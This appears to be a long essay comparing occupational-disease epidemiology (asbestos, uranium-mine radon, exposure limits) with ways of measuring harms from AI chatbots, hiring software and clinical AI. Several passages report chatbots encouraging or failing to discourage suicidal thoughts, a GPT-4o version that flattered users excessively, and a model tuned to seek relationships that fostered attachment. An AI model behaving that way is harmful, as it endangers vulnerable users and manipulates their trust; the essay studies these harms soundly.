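Companies that run chatbots can see much more than a newspaper can. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that around 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was over a million people a week.

Mengesha and colleagues used the figure to estimate how many conversations Americans had with chatbots in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and then how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They started from ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed 18 percent were American and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the result up to include other chatbots. Their estimate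 of weekly users in the United States rose from 34 million to 243 million over the period. They applied 0.15 percent to each week's users and added up the months, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The assumed share of harmful replies is based on OpenAI's tests of how its models handled difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It is 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year, as newer models took over.

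| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful replies per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

The chance of a harmful reply fell by almost half, while the number of people receiving one rose. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "Mitigating", meaning that use is growing but the harm per use is not. An engineer checking whether the new safeguards work should use the rate in the last row, while a health official planning crisis services should use the number of people in the row above it.

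The weakest assumption is that OpenAI's 0.15 percent holds for every chatbot in both years. OpenAI measured it once, for one product, and warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the result a lot. The figure also covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is narrower than seeking support over suicidal thoughts. If the true share were twice as high in both years, both totals would double. The bottom row would not change, because the share multiplies conversations and harmful replies equally. The threefold rise in conversations comes only from the growth in users, so it would be wrong if people had become more or less likely to raise the subject.

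The bottom row depends instead on the assumed shares of bad replies. The 0.60 for 2024 is the assumed share, which the researchers applied to every month of that year. OpenAI chose challenging conversations for its tests, so ordinary ones probably went better. But applying OpenAI's improvement to its rivals is generous. If the other chatbots handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and didn't improve at all, there would have been about 5 million harmful replies, or 0.42 per conversation. That is still clearly below 0.60, so the rate would have fallen even under this fairly harsh assumption.

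Mengesha and colleagues put a weight of 58.6 percent on "Mitigating", 31.6 percent on the data being too uncertain to classify, and 9.8 percent on "Escalating", which would mean that harm per conversation had risen. These weights are less precise than the decimals suggest, because they come from the researchers' rough guess that their harm figures could be off by a factor of two and their conversation figures by a factor of 1.5.

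They also differ from occupational medicine in what they count as exposure and harm. Each conversation is one exposure, whether it lasts two minutes or all night, so the estimate cannot show whether long use is worse. A harmful reply is closer to a dose than to an illness or a death, and nobody knows how many of the 4 million did any damage.

### A signal and a measurement

The same researchers searched the two databases for cases of the problem. The OECD monitor returned 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database returned 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. These counts are almost useless for estimating how common the problem was.

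The databases were still useful as an early warning. Both 2024 entries in the AI Incident Database were suicides, and both came well before OpenAI released any figures. An early entry can show researchers and regulators where to look, much as Creech's report prompted other companies to go back through their death records, but they need another source to learn how many people are affected.

Surveys could detect some harms that nobody reports. American officials estimate hearing loss among workers from a national household survey, because hearing fades too gradually for anyone to report a case. A similar survey could detect harm among former content moderators if it asked about past jobs as well as sleep and mood. Surveys would be worse at detecting lost skill, because AI software hides the loss. To measure it in radiologists, someone would have to test them with the software switched off.

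For biased rankings and harmful chatbot replies, the companies hold most of the evidence. From July 2027, a separate California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, will require operators to report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how often a chatbot replied badly. OpenAI published its 0.15 percent figure voluntarily, and as of May 2026 Google had released no equivalent for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

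## Comparing exposed and unexposed people

OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent cannot show whether ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal, because people who never use a chatbot also plan suicide. Researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use one to find out. Specialists in occupational disease do this with a cohort study, which follows a defined group of exposed people and compares their rate of illness or death with that of others. Much of what they know about the method comes from studying asbestos, a fibrous mineral used in fireproof cloth and pipe insulation.

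### Scarred lungs in British factories

In February 1928, Britain's factory inspectors learned of an asbestos worker with badly scarred lungs in a Glasgow hospital. They knew of only two earlier deaths that doctors had linked to asbestos dust. Edward Merewether, a doctor on their staff, investigated whether the case was a coincidence. He examined 374 asbestos workers and excluded 11 whose earlier jobs, such as quarrying, might have damaged their lungs. Of the other 363, 95 had definite fibrosis, or scarring (Merewether and Price, 1930, *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*).

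| Years in the industry | Workers examined | With fibrosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Merewether had no unexposed group and judged each chest against his own idea of what was normal among industrial workers who didn't breathe dust. The convincing comparison was between workers with more and less exposure. Spinners, who had the least dusty work, did not reach a high rate of fibrosis until about their fifteenth year, while workers in the dustier jobs reached one after about five years.

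He had picked long-serving workers, so he corrected for this and estimated that just under one in eight people doing such work had fibrosis. The true proportion was probably higher, because all but one of the people he examined were at work that day, and he therefore missed nearly everyone who had left because of illness.

The survey persuaded the inspectors that the dust caused the disease and that ventilation could almost eliminate it. Regulations followed in 1931. *Too little, too late?* (Bartrip, 1998) describes how the inspectors negotiated them with the manufacturers. A committee of two inspectors and three company representatives set the dust level in an ordinary spinning room as its "dust datum" and required special measures only where the air was dustier. But Merewether had written that dust must fall below the level in spinning rooms, where his own figures showed long-serving spinners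 falling ill. The unions saw the proposals only after the manufacturers had agreed to them. Bartrip defends the inspectors against critics who, he thinks, judge them with hindsight. He sees no reason to doubt that everyone involved sincerely, though mistakenly, expected ventilation to solve the problem.

The rules also left most of the people at risk unprotected. They covered parts of the manufacturing process but not the men who cut and fitted asbestos in ships and buildings. The epidemiologist David Ozonoff points out that Price had already warned of the danger in shipbuilding and insulation work. Enforcement was weak even in the factories, where Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, count two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules also dealt only with scarring, because nobody had yet shown that asbestos caused cancer.

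### Eleven deaths in Rochdale

Lung cancer was harder to blame on asbestos, because people who have never been exposed to asbestos also get it. By 1955 British inspectors had records of 365 people who had died with asbestosis, the lung scarring caused by asbestos, and 65 of them had cancer of the lung or its lining. Sceptics replied that hospitals were more likely to perform autopsies on complicated cases, which would make the combination look more common than it was.

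In 1953 Turner Brothers Asbestos asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its factory in Rochdale, England. Doll started with a list of workers instead of a list of deaths, which removed the sceptics' objection. He identified 113 men who had worked with asbestos for at least twenty years and calculated that, at the rates for British men in general, 0.8 of them would have died of lung cancer. Eleven had died of it. Chance would produce a gap that large in about one in a billion such studies. Doll cautiously put the men's risk at about ten times the normal one.

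The company's directors tried to stop Doll from publishing, but he did so in 1955. *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology* (Tweedale, 2007) reports that he revised his drafts to suggest that the 1931 rules had removed the hazard, and that some historians suspect company pressure. The study therefore did little to change the regulations, although it persuaded officials that asbestos had caused lung cancer in the past. Britain took another thirty years to compensate workers for the disease, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

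A 1965 update suggested that the danger to life might have gone completely, although only 198 men had twenty years' service by 1961. In the 1970s Doll and Julian Peto found more lung cancers than expected among men who had started after 1933 too. A disease that takes decades to appear reflects working conditions from decades ago, so employers can always answer that conditions have improved since, and nobody can test the claim for another twenty years. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna".

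### Counting from a union's records

Irving Selikoff, a physician in New York, had noticed asbestos disease in 15 of 17 patients from one factory. The company refused him its records, so he used those of the insulation workers' union. The union's members seldom left the trade, and its welfare fund recorded when and where members died. The cohort in *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (Selikoff, Churg and Hammond, 1964) was the 632 men on the union's rolls at the end of 1942, whatever they did afterwards. The researchers followed them for twenty years and counted each man only from twenty years after his first exposure, because earlier studies had found that cancers rarely appeared sooner.

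The researchers then worked out how many deaths to expect. For example, men aged 60 to 64 contributed 255 years of observation between 1958 and 1962. Lung cancer and a few related cancers killed 17 in every 10,000 white American men of that age each year, so they expected 0.4 deaths in this group. The expected deaths for all ages and periods added up to 6.6, but 45 men had died of these cancers.

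| | Deaths from all causes | Expected | Ratio | Cancer of the lung or its lining | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–47 | 28 | 39.7 | 0.7 | 6 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| 1948–52 | 54 | 50.8 | 1.1 | 8 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 1953–57 | 85 | 56.6 | 1.5 | 13 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 1958–62 | 88 | 54.4 | 1.6 | 18 | 2.4 | 7.5 |

The researchers didn't know how much the dead men had smoked. But even if all 632 insulators had been heavy smokers, smoking alone could not have raised their lung cancer rate to 6.8 times the normal one. If every American man had smoked at least a pack a day, the national rate would have been only about 3.4 times as high.

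These men had light and intermittent exposure, often to materials that were only 2 to 20 percent asbestos. If they were dying at this rate, the electricians and carpenters who worked beside them might be too, and the danger reached far beyond the factories that Britain had regulated. OSHA, which began work in 1971, issued an emergency limit for asbestos that December and its first full standard in June 1972. The standard limited average exposure to 5 fibres per millilitre of air, falling to 2 in 1976, and covered building sites as well as factories.

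By then hardly anyone disputed that asbestos caused cancer. But the insulators' records contained no dust measurements, so OSHA could not tell from them how much exposure was dangerous. It chose its limit mainly to prevent asbestosis and hoped the limit would also prevent some cancers. The same studies later helped workers win the lawsuits that bankrupted several manufacturers.

### Relative risk and attributable fraction

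The figure of 6.8 is a relative risk (RR), the rate of a harm among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. The attributable fraction is the share of cases due to the exposure. Takala and his colleagues calculated it as a share of all cases, but among exposed people alone it is (RR − 1)/RR. For the insulators it is 5.8/6.8, or 85 percent, which is about 38 of the 45 deaths. If an exposure raises a risk by a fifth, the relative risk is 1.2 and the attributable fraction is 17 percent.

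The fractions of cases attributable to two causes can add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't be read as shares of the blame. Gee and Greenberg cite a later finding that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking alone by 10, and the two together by over 50. Among insulators who smoked, about 80 percent of the lung cancers would not have occurred without asbestos, and about 90 percent would not have occurred without tobacco. In 1982 Doll told the Rochdale workers that they could reduce their risk more by giving up smoking than the company could by giving up asbestos. He may well have been right about the smokers, but that did not make the asbestos any less dangerous. A similar argument is likely over chatbots. A developer could truthfully say that most of the users who came to harm were already ill or lonely, but the chatbot might still have been a necessary part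 of the cause in most of those cases.

### How large a study has to be

A relative risk of 1.2 is much harder to detect than one of 6.8. Suppose a study would find E cases on average if the exposure were harmless. The actual number varies by chance, but its square root has a standard deviation of about one half, whether E is 10 or 1,000. By convention, researchers want at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. To meet both conditions, the square roots of the expected counts with and without the effect must differ by 2.8 standard deviations, which is 1.4. The study therefore needs E to be at least (1.4/(√RR − 1))², where RR is the relative risk.

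| Relative risk | Attributable fraction | Expected cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 85% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 39 |
| 1.2 | 17% | 215 |

The formula is rough when the numbers are small, but Doll's 0.8 expected deaths and Selikoff's 6.6 were clearly enough to detect risks as large as the ones they found. Selikoff had about 8,700 years of observation from the insulators, and he would have needed about 285,000 to detect a relative risk of 1.2 for the same cancers.

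The rarer a harm is, the more chatbot users a study must follow. First psychotic episodes are so rare that a study would have to follow 860,000 users for a year to expect 215 cases. If one user in twenty would become depressed in an ordinary year, 4,300 users would be enough to expect the same number. Cohort studies are therefore most useful for common harms, where clusters of cases are least useful.

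Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are based on a normal rate that is already known, as it nearly was for lung cancer. Nobody publishes a national rate of loneliness among people who don't use chatbots, so researchers would have to recruit their own comparison group. If the two groups were the same size, each would need about twice as many expected cases.

### Healthy workers and lonely users

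A larger study reduces the role of chance but does not remove differences between the groups being compared. In the first five years of Selikoff's study, 28 insulators died, against 39.7 expected from national death rates for men their age. Fewer died because the men on the rolls in 1942 were fit enough to do a physical job, whereas the national figures include people who were already too ill to work. Epidemiologists call this the healthy-worker effect. It wears off within five to ten years, but until then it can hide a real hazard. In a group this healthy, a hazard that raised the death rate by a fifth would still leave it about 15 percent below the national rate.

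A related error comes from looking only at the people who remain. The factory inspector Lucy Deane wrote in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it, and that only reliable death statistics could prove the harm. Gee and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy". In the 1980s, people at British factories pointed to the retired asbestos workers at the pensioners' party as evidence of safety, which left out those who had died. Likewise, a survey of a chatbot's current users leaves out anyone who stopped using it after a breakdown.

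With chatbots, selection can also work in the other direction. Fit people took up insulation work, but lonely or depressed people may be more likely to take up long conversations with a machine, which would make a harmless product look dangerous. In early 2026, Roy Perlis and colleagues published a survey of nearly 21,000 American adults in which the odds of at least moderate depression were about 30 percent higher among people who used generative AI every day. Because the survey asked about use and mood at the same time, it can't establish which came first. The result would also appear if 10 percent of people who are not depressed use AI daily and about 13 percent of depressed people do, perhaps because they are at home more or sleep badly. Selikoff could show that smoking was too weak to explain a relative risk of 6.8, but even a small difference between two groups could explain a ratio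 of 1.3.

### Trials of chatbots

Randomisation deals with self-selection by assigning exposures by chance. In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported a trial of 981 adults who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three forms of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or free). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

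Differences between the assigned groups were mostly small. Voice seemed to do slightly better than text at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations went with slightly more loneliness but less dependence. The trial's most widely quoted finding is that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up worse on all four measures. That finding is observational and has the same weakness as the survey, because the researchers randomised only the type of chatbot and conversation, and participants chose how long to talk. Adjusting for initial loneliness helps only partly, since a person whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more.

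Everyone in the trial used a chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start, but without an unexposed group nobody can tell whether the chatbot contributed.

A larger trial came closer to setting a dose. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) altered a language model internally to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and assigned about 3,500 people to different versions. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but showed growing signs of attachment to them. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, so attachment did not rise steadily with the dose. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to mental health or social life.

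Some trials have an unexposed group, and they can show benefits. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2025) gave a chatbot built for therapy to about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the chatbot group. Staff monitored the conversations, so the trial is poor evidence about someone using a companion app alone at night, but it shows that "chatbot use" is too broad a category for a single relative risk.

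All three trials lasted about a month. Merewether found no fibrosis among 89 people with less than five years in the asbestos industry. If he had examined only them, he would have found no evidence that asbestos caused fibrosis. Nobody knows whether dependence on a chatbot takes weeks or years to develop, so a month without clear harm is only weak evidence of safety.

### Trials of skill

Loss of skill is easier to study, because researchers can test every participant and don't have to wait for rare cases. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a trial from Anthropic in which 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz shortly afterwards, the AI group scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. The AI group had finished the task only about two minutes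 sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. People who asked the assistant to explain things did much better in the quiz than people who had it write the code. Having the assistant write the code may explain the gap between the groups, but participants chose how to use it, so this is another comparison between people who chose their own exposure.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found something similar in a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, published in 2025. Students with a standard chatbot did 48 percent better on math practice problems. When the researchers took the chatbot away, those students did 17 percent worse on an exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. This evidence is useful to regulators because it identifies a design change that developers could make.

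Both trials tested whether people acquire a skill, but the worry about the radiologist is that she will lose one. The best-known evidence on that is a 2025 study of four Polish clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. In late 2021 the clinics began using AI to spot growths in the bowel during some of their colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

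Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. A heavier workload is more likely, because the clinics went from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. The study also had no comparison clinics that never used the software, so it is unclear whether detection was falling for some other reason. The results are a reasonable basis for a larger trial but probably not enough evidence for a rule.

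### Audits of hiring software

An auditor can test hiring software without real applicants by submitting invented applications with randomly assigned details, such as names. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names assigned at random. Résumés with names common among white Americans drew about 50 percent more calls than those with names common among Black Americans. Because the names were assigned at random, self-selection could not explain the gap.

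The same method is much cheaper with software. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three language models on more than 500 real résumés. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of the comparisons and names associated with women in only 11 percent. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had several other models score about 361,000 résumés and found higher scores for women and lower ones for Black men. These differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. The two studies disagree about women, probably because they tested different models in different ways. A gap of two points would mean about one fewer success for the woman with sixty applications. She could never detect that herself, but a test with hundreds of thousands of résumés shows it clearly.

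These audits tested general models in a laboratory, whereas an employer buys a product with its own settings, and a recruiter may overrule it. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use such products to publish a yearly audit comparing how often the software selects people of each sex and race. The result is a ratio of two rates, like a relative risk, and American regulators use the same ratio in their four-fifths rule. But Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their software is covered, so the missing audits might mean that most employers don't use such software or that many of them ignore the law.

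### Comparisons that are getting harder

No ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign people to breathe asbestos dust for twenty years. Researchers can randomly assign people to use AI because most participants expect it to help them, or at least not to hurt them. Such trials will probably be allowed only while the harm is small or in doubt. If a few trials clearly showed that some kind of chatbot made people ill, running another would be unethical, and researchers could only observe people who had chosen to use it.

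A trial also needs people in the comparison group to stay unexposed, which is becoming difficult as chatbots spread. Suppose heavy use raises a risk by a fifth, and a third of the comparison group uses a chatbot heavily. The measured relative risk falls from 1.2 to about 1.13, and the number of expected cases the study needs rises from 215 to more than 500. People who avoid AI altogether may soon be too unusual to make a good comparison for anyone else, for example because they are much older or more suspicious of technology.

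Asbestos researchers had a mild form of this problem. Selikoff, in *Cancer Risk of Asbestos Exposure*, notes that pathologists had found asbestos fibres in the lungs of ordinary city dwellers, so the national death rates already included some exposed people. He got round this by comparing workers with each other, as Merewether had. Among men who worked in one asbestos factory during and after the Second World War, those who stayed for three months or less had 3.9 times the expected number of lung cancer deaths, and those who stayed for more than a year had 10.6 times. Researchers could compare light and heavy users of a chatbot in the same way, but the results would be harder to interpret because the length of a conversation depends on how the user feels, whereas length of employment depended partly on things like being called up for military service.

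The exposure also keeps changing, whereas asbestos fibres stayed the same for decades even as dust levels fell. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. A cohort study that measured exposure in hours of use would have missed this change. The model that Fang and her colleagues tested has since disappeared from ChatGPT, so OpenAI can argue that the old findings no longer apply to its current models, as Turner Brothers argued about its factory after 1931. The claim may be true, but a four-year study could not check it before the models changed again.

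Hospitals and employers adopt AI in different years, so those that have not yet started can serve as a comparison group for those that have. Officials could decide the order by lottery. For the Polish study, that would have meant testing doctors at several clinics without the software, installing it at half of the clinics, and testing all the doctors without it again a year later.

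## Measuring exposure and setting a limit

A trial like that could show that the software erodes doctors' skill, but not how much use is too much. A regulator who wants to limit an exposure without banning it has to pick a number. That requires a quantity that represents the exposure, an instrument to measure it, a dose-response relationship (how the risk of harm changes as exposure rises) and a decision about how much risk to accept. OSHA had few air measurements when it set its limits for asbestos and vinyl chloride. But officials had been measuring the air in American uranium mines since about 1950.

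### Limits adopted by vote

Most American workplace limits did not come from measurements of that kind. In 1938, industrial hygienists from various levels of government founded the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which is a professional society despite its name, not an agency. It adopted its first list of 148 limits in 1946, according to ISHN's *Defining the science of occupational and environmental health*, a trade magazine article. Members approved limits by a straight vote and had approved nearly 400 by 1968, according to *A Short History of Private and Public Activities*, a chapter in a report for Congress. Each limit was supposed to be a level that nearly all workers could breathe day after day without harm. The list therefore assumed that every substance had a threshold, a dose below which it has no effect.

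For a short time, the law that created OSHA let the agency adopt existing standards without holding hearings on each one. In 1971 OSHA used this power to adopt most of the 1968 list, including the limit of 500 parts per million for vinyl chloride.

Two later studies cast doubt on the list. In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem found that unpublished information from companies had been important in setting the limits for 104 substances. In 1990, S. A. Roach and Stephen Rappaport compared limits with the studies the ACGIH had cited for them. The limits corresponded poorly to the levels at which workers fell ill but quite well to the levels then common in factories. Many seem to have been set at levels industry could already meet. The limits have also lasted; ISHN reported in 2015 that OSHA had not updated 95 percent of its limits since 1971.

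### Radon in the uranium mines

Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into the air of a mine. The main danger comes from the elements radon decays into, which lodge in the lungs and irradiate them. In the 1950s, scientists devised a unit for measuring these elements, then called radon daughters. The unit, the working level, is a fixed amount of radiation energy per litre of air. A miner who breathes air at one working level for 170 hours, about a month's work, receives one working level month (WLM). A year at that level comes to 12 WLM.

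In the old mining districts of central Europe, lung cancer had caused between 30 and 70 percent of miners' deaths. Worried by this record, the US Public Health Service began studying American uranium miners in 1950. The study found radon levels as high as those in the European mines and no mechanical ventilation. Two years later, about 45 percent of the mines exceeded 10 working levels and 16 percent exceeded 50. Joseph Wagoner, an epidemiologist who worked on the study, gave these figures at a hearing printed as the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Occupational Health Hazards of Older Workers in New Mexico* (1980).

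The government was the only buyer of uranium, which it wanted for nuclear weapons. *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines* (1998), by the Labor Department's historian, Judson MacLaury, describes how each agency left the mines to another. The Atomic Energy Commission regulated radiation only outside the mines, and the Bureau of Mines had no authority to inspect them. The Labor Department had authority under a 1936 law on government contractors but deferred to the other two for years. It began inspections in 1959 with the Bureau's help and stopped in 1962, when the Bureau withdrew. The Public Health Service had reported in 1960 that veteran miners were getting lung cancer at five times the expected rate. Several states responded by requiring ventilation but enforced it unevenly.

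On 9 March 1967 the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story by John Reistrup about John Morrill, a uranium miner dying of lung cancer. The Labor Secretary, Willard Wirtz, read it that morning. He had known nothing about the problem and soon learned that he had the power to act on it.

Almost nothing in the story was new to the government. The *New York Times* had covered similar testimony in 1959, with little effect. This time the *Post* followed up with more articles and with editorials about "death mines", and Congress had hearings planned for May. The case supports the suspicion that even slow diseases need a sudden event to prompt action, though here the event was a newspaper story about seven-year-old evidence.

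### Thirty-six, twelve or four

Reistrup's story appeared on the day staff of the Federal Radiation Council, which advised the president, met companies and unions to discuss a limit. The staff proposed 12 WLM a year. Mining companies called that desirable but said 36 was more feasible and still acceptably safe. The unions wanted 4.

The Federal Radiation Council's *Guidance for the Control of Radiation Hazards in Uranium Mining* (1967) has figures that help explain these positions. A limit of 36 WLM a year allows an average of 3 working levels, and about 86 percent of miners were already at or below that in the summer of 1966. Only about 31 percent were at or below the 1 working level the staff's proposal required. Eleven large mines estimated that keeping their average at 2 working levels instead of 10 cost an extra $7 million over ten years, and that going from 2 to 1 would cost another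 $7.5 million, more than the entire reduction from 10 to 2.

The council met on 4 May and split three to three on the unions' figure. Wirtz had expected a deadlock, and the next day he announced his own limit of 3.6 WLM a year, to take effect after a transition period.

At the hearings Chet Holifield, a California congressman who had dealt with radiation for twenty years, attacked the decision. He objected, among other things, that nobody could measure exposure well enough to prove whether a mine had obeyed the limit. He had a point. An inspector usually sampled the air at one spot for ten minutes, and inspectors visited some mines less than once a year. In a 1962 test, the Bureau of Mines followed a miner through areas that ranged from 0.3 to 6.4 working levels. His average exposure, weighted by the time he spent in each area, was 1.0. A simple average of the air samples would have been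 a poor estimate of his exposure.

Wirtz issued his rule in June, with 12 WLM as the interim limit and 3.6 from January 1969. He admitted that the data were weak but thought them as good as those behind any other standard. By August, inspectors had visited most of the country's uranium mines and found that the majority exceeded even the interim limit. The Johnson administration then raised the final limit to 4 and postponed it to 1971. The Nixon administration allowed exceptions for individual mines and delayed the limit another six months, to July. According to MacLaury, the affair also drew Wirtz into the campaign for a general law on workplace safety, which produced OSHA.

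Wagoner's figures for white underground miners show 62 deaths from lung cancer by September 1967, against 10 expected, and an estimated 205 by the end of 1978, against 40 expected. About two thirds of the excess deaths therefore came after Wirtz set the limit, mostly because of air the men had breathed before then.

### How the curve decides the limit

Wirtz defended his limit of 3.6 WLM a year by claiming that it would add nothing to the normal rate of lung cancer, while 12 WLM a year would triple it. The council's report contains the best evidence then available, an analysis of 1,981 white miners who had started underground before July 1955, covering deaths over the following ten years.

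| Total exposure (WLM) | Lung cancer deaths | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 120 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| 120–359 | 5 | 1.04 | 4.8 |
| 360–839 | 3 | 1.22 | 2.5 |
| 840–1,799 | 8 | 1.01 | 7.9 |
| 1,800–3,719 | 9 | 0.66 | 14 |
| 3,720 and over | 7 | 0.15 | 47 |

Thirty years at 12 WLM a year comes to 360 WLM. The two exposure groups on either side of that total had 8 deaths against 2.3 expected, roughly the tripling that Wirtz described. Thirty years at 3.6 WLM a year comes to 108, which falls in the lowest exposure group. That group had 2 deaths against 1.05 expected, and chance alone would produce two or more about 28 percent of the time. The data did not prove harm at that level, but they were far too sparse to rule it out.

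Suppose Wirtz was right that the extra risk at 12 WLM is 200 percent. If risk rises in a straight line from zero, the extra risk at 3.6 WLM is three tenths of that, or 60 percent. Wirtz needed to assume a threshold to get no extra risk at 3.6 WLM. Other curves through the same point at 12 WLM give quite different risks at the lower exposure.

| Assumed curve | Extra risk at 3.6 WLM a year | Yearly limit that keeps extra risk to 20% |
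|---|---|---|
| No effect up to 3.6, then a straight line | 0% | 4.4 WLM |
| Risk rises with the square of the dose | 18% | 3.8 WLM |
| Straight line from zero | 60% | 1.2 WLM |
| Risk rises with the square root of the dose | 110% | 0.12 WLM |

All four curves match at the one exposure where the evidence is supposed to be good, but the limits they imply differ by a factor of 37.

Later evidence went against the threshold. A federal monograph, *Radon daughter exposure and respiratory cancer quantitative and temporal aspects* (1971), found a clear excess of cancer down to the group with 120 to 359 WLM. The risk per unit of exposure seemed higher at low exposures, as in the last row of the table. The monograph warned that cutting the limit from 12 to 4 might not cut cancers in proportion.

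In the best modern estimate, risk rises with exposure in something closer to a straight line. *Lung Cancer and Radon* (Bertke, Deffner and colleagues, 2022) pooled records of 57,873 uranium miners in five countries who were first employed in 1960 or later, when measurements were better. The rate of lung cancer rose by 133 percent of the normal rate for each 100 WLM. A miner who received 12 WLM a year would reach Wirtz's tripling after about twelve and a half years, while one who received 3.6 would then have a risk 60 percent above normal. These figures are averages, and the risk per WLM was higher for some miners, including those exposed at low intensity.

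Wirtz was therefore probably wrong that 3.6 WLM added nothing, although he was right to prefer it to 12. NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1987) proposed a ceiling of 1 WLM a year and urged mines to keep exposure as low as they could. The federal mine safety rule, MSHA's *30 CFR 57.5038*, still sets the limit at 4. Based on the average that Bertke and colleagues found, a miner exposed to 4 WLM a year for thirty years would have about 2.6 times the normal rate of lung cancer.

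### The Red Book and the straight line

By the early 1980s American agencies were producing wildly different estimates of risk from the same studies, because each made its own assumptions about low doses. Congress asked for advice, and in 1983 the National Research Council published a report that officials came to call the Red Book. It divided the assessment of a risk into four steps:

1. Hazard identification: can the substance cause the harm at all?
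2. Dose-response assessment: how does the risk change with the dose?
3. Exposure assessment: how much of it do people actually receive?
4. Risk characterisation: how many people are likely to be harmed, and how sure is anyone of that?

The Red Book kept these steps apart from risk management, the decision about what to do. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recommends the same separation for AI because without it, officials can shape the science to suit a policy or present a policy choice as a scientific result. Wirtz did something like the second when he claimed that 3.6 WLM was harmless. It would have been easier to defend, though probably harder to announce, if he had said that some men would still die at 3.6 and that he judged it the lowest level the mines could reach.

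Since the 1950s, radiation protection has relied on the straight line through zero and the rule that exposures should be as low as reasonably achievable. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon the straight line. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the commission to reconsider both principles, saying they "lack sound scientific basis", and to adopt fixed limits within eighteen months. The order cited no new evidence. The essay treats it as an example of changing policy by changing a default assumption. The order does not change the miners' limit, which a different agency sets.

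The straight line is still an assumption at very low doses. By the rough formula used above for cohort studies, detecting an extra risk of 5 percent takes about 3,200 expected cases. Bertke and colleagues had 1,217 lung cancer deaths across all levels of exposure. They also studied radon, whose radiation does its damage over a very short range, so their results don't settle what X-rays or gamma rays do.

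### Three hours with a chatbot

Several governments have begun to tie reminders to how long people use companion chatbots. California's *SB243* requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. An earlier draft would have repeated the notice that the chatbot is artificial for all users, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also sets a three-hour interval and covers adults, but its notice only has to say that the user is not talking to a human. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

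The dose in all three is unbroken time. Companies can measure that to the second, which is much better than a ten-minute air sample, but it is less clear that time is the right thing to measure. A girl who talks to a companion for an hour before school, an hour at lunch and two hours at night has used it for four hours and might never see a reminder. An hour of homework also counts the same as an hour discussing whether anyone would miss her.

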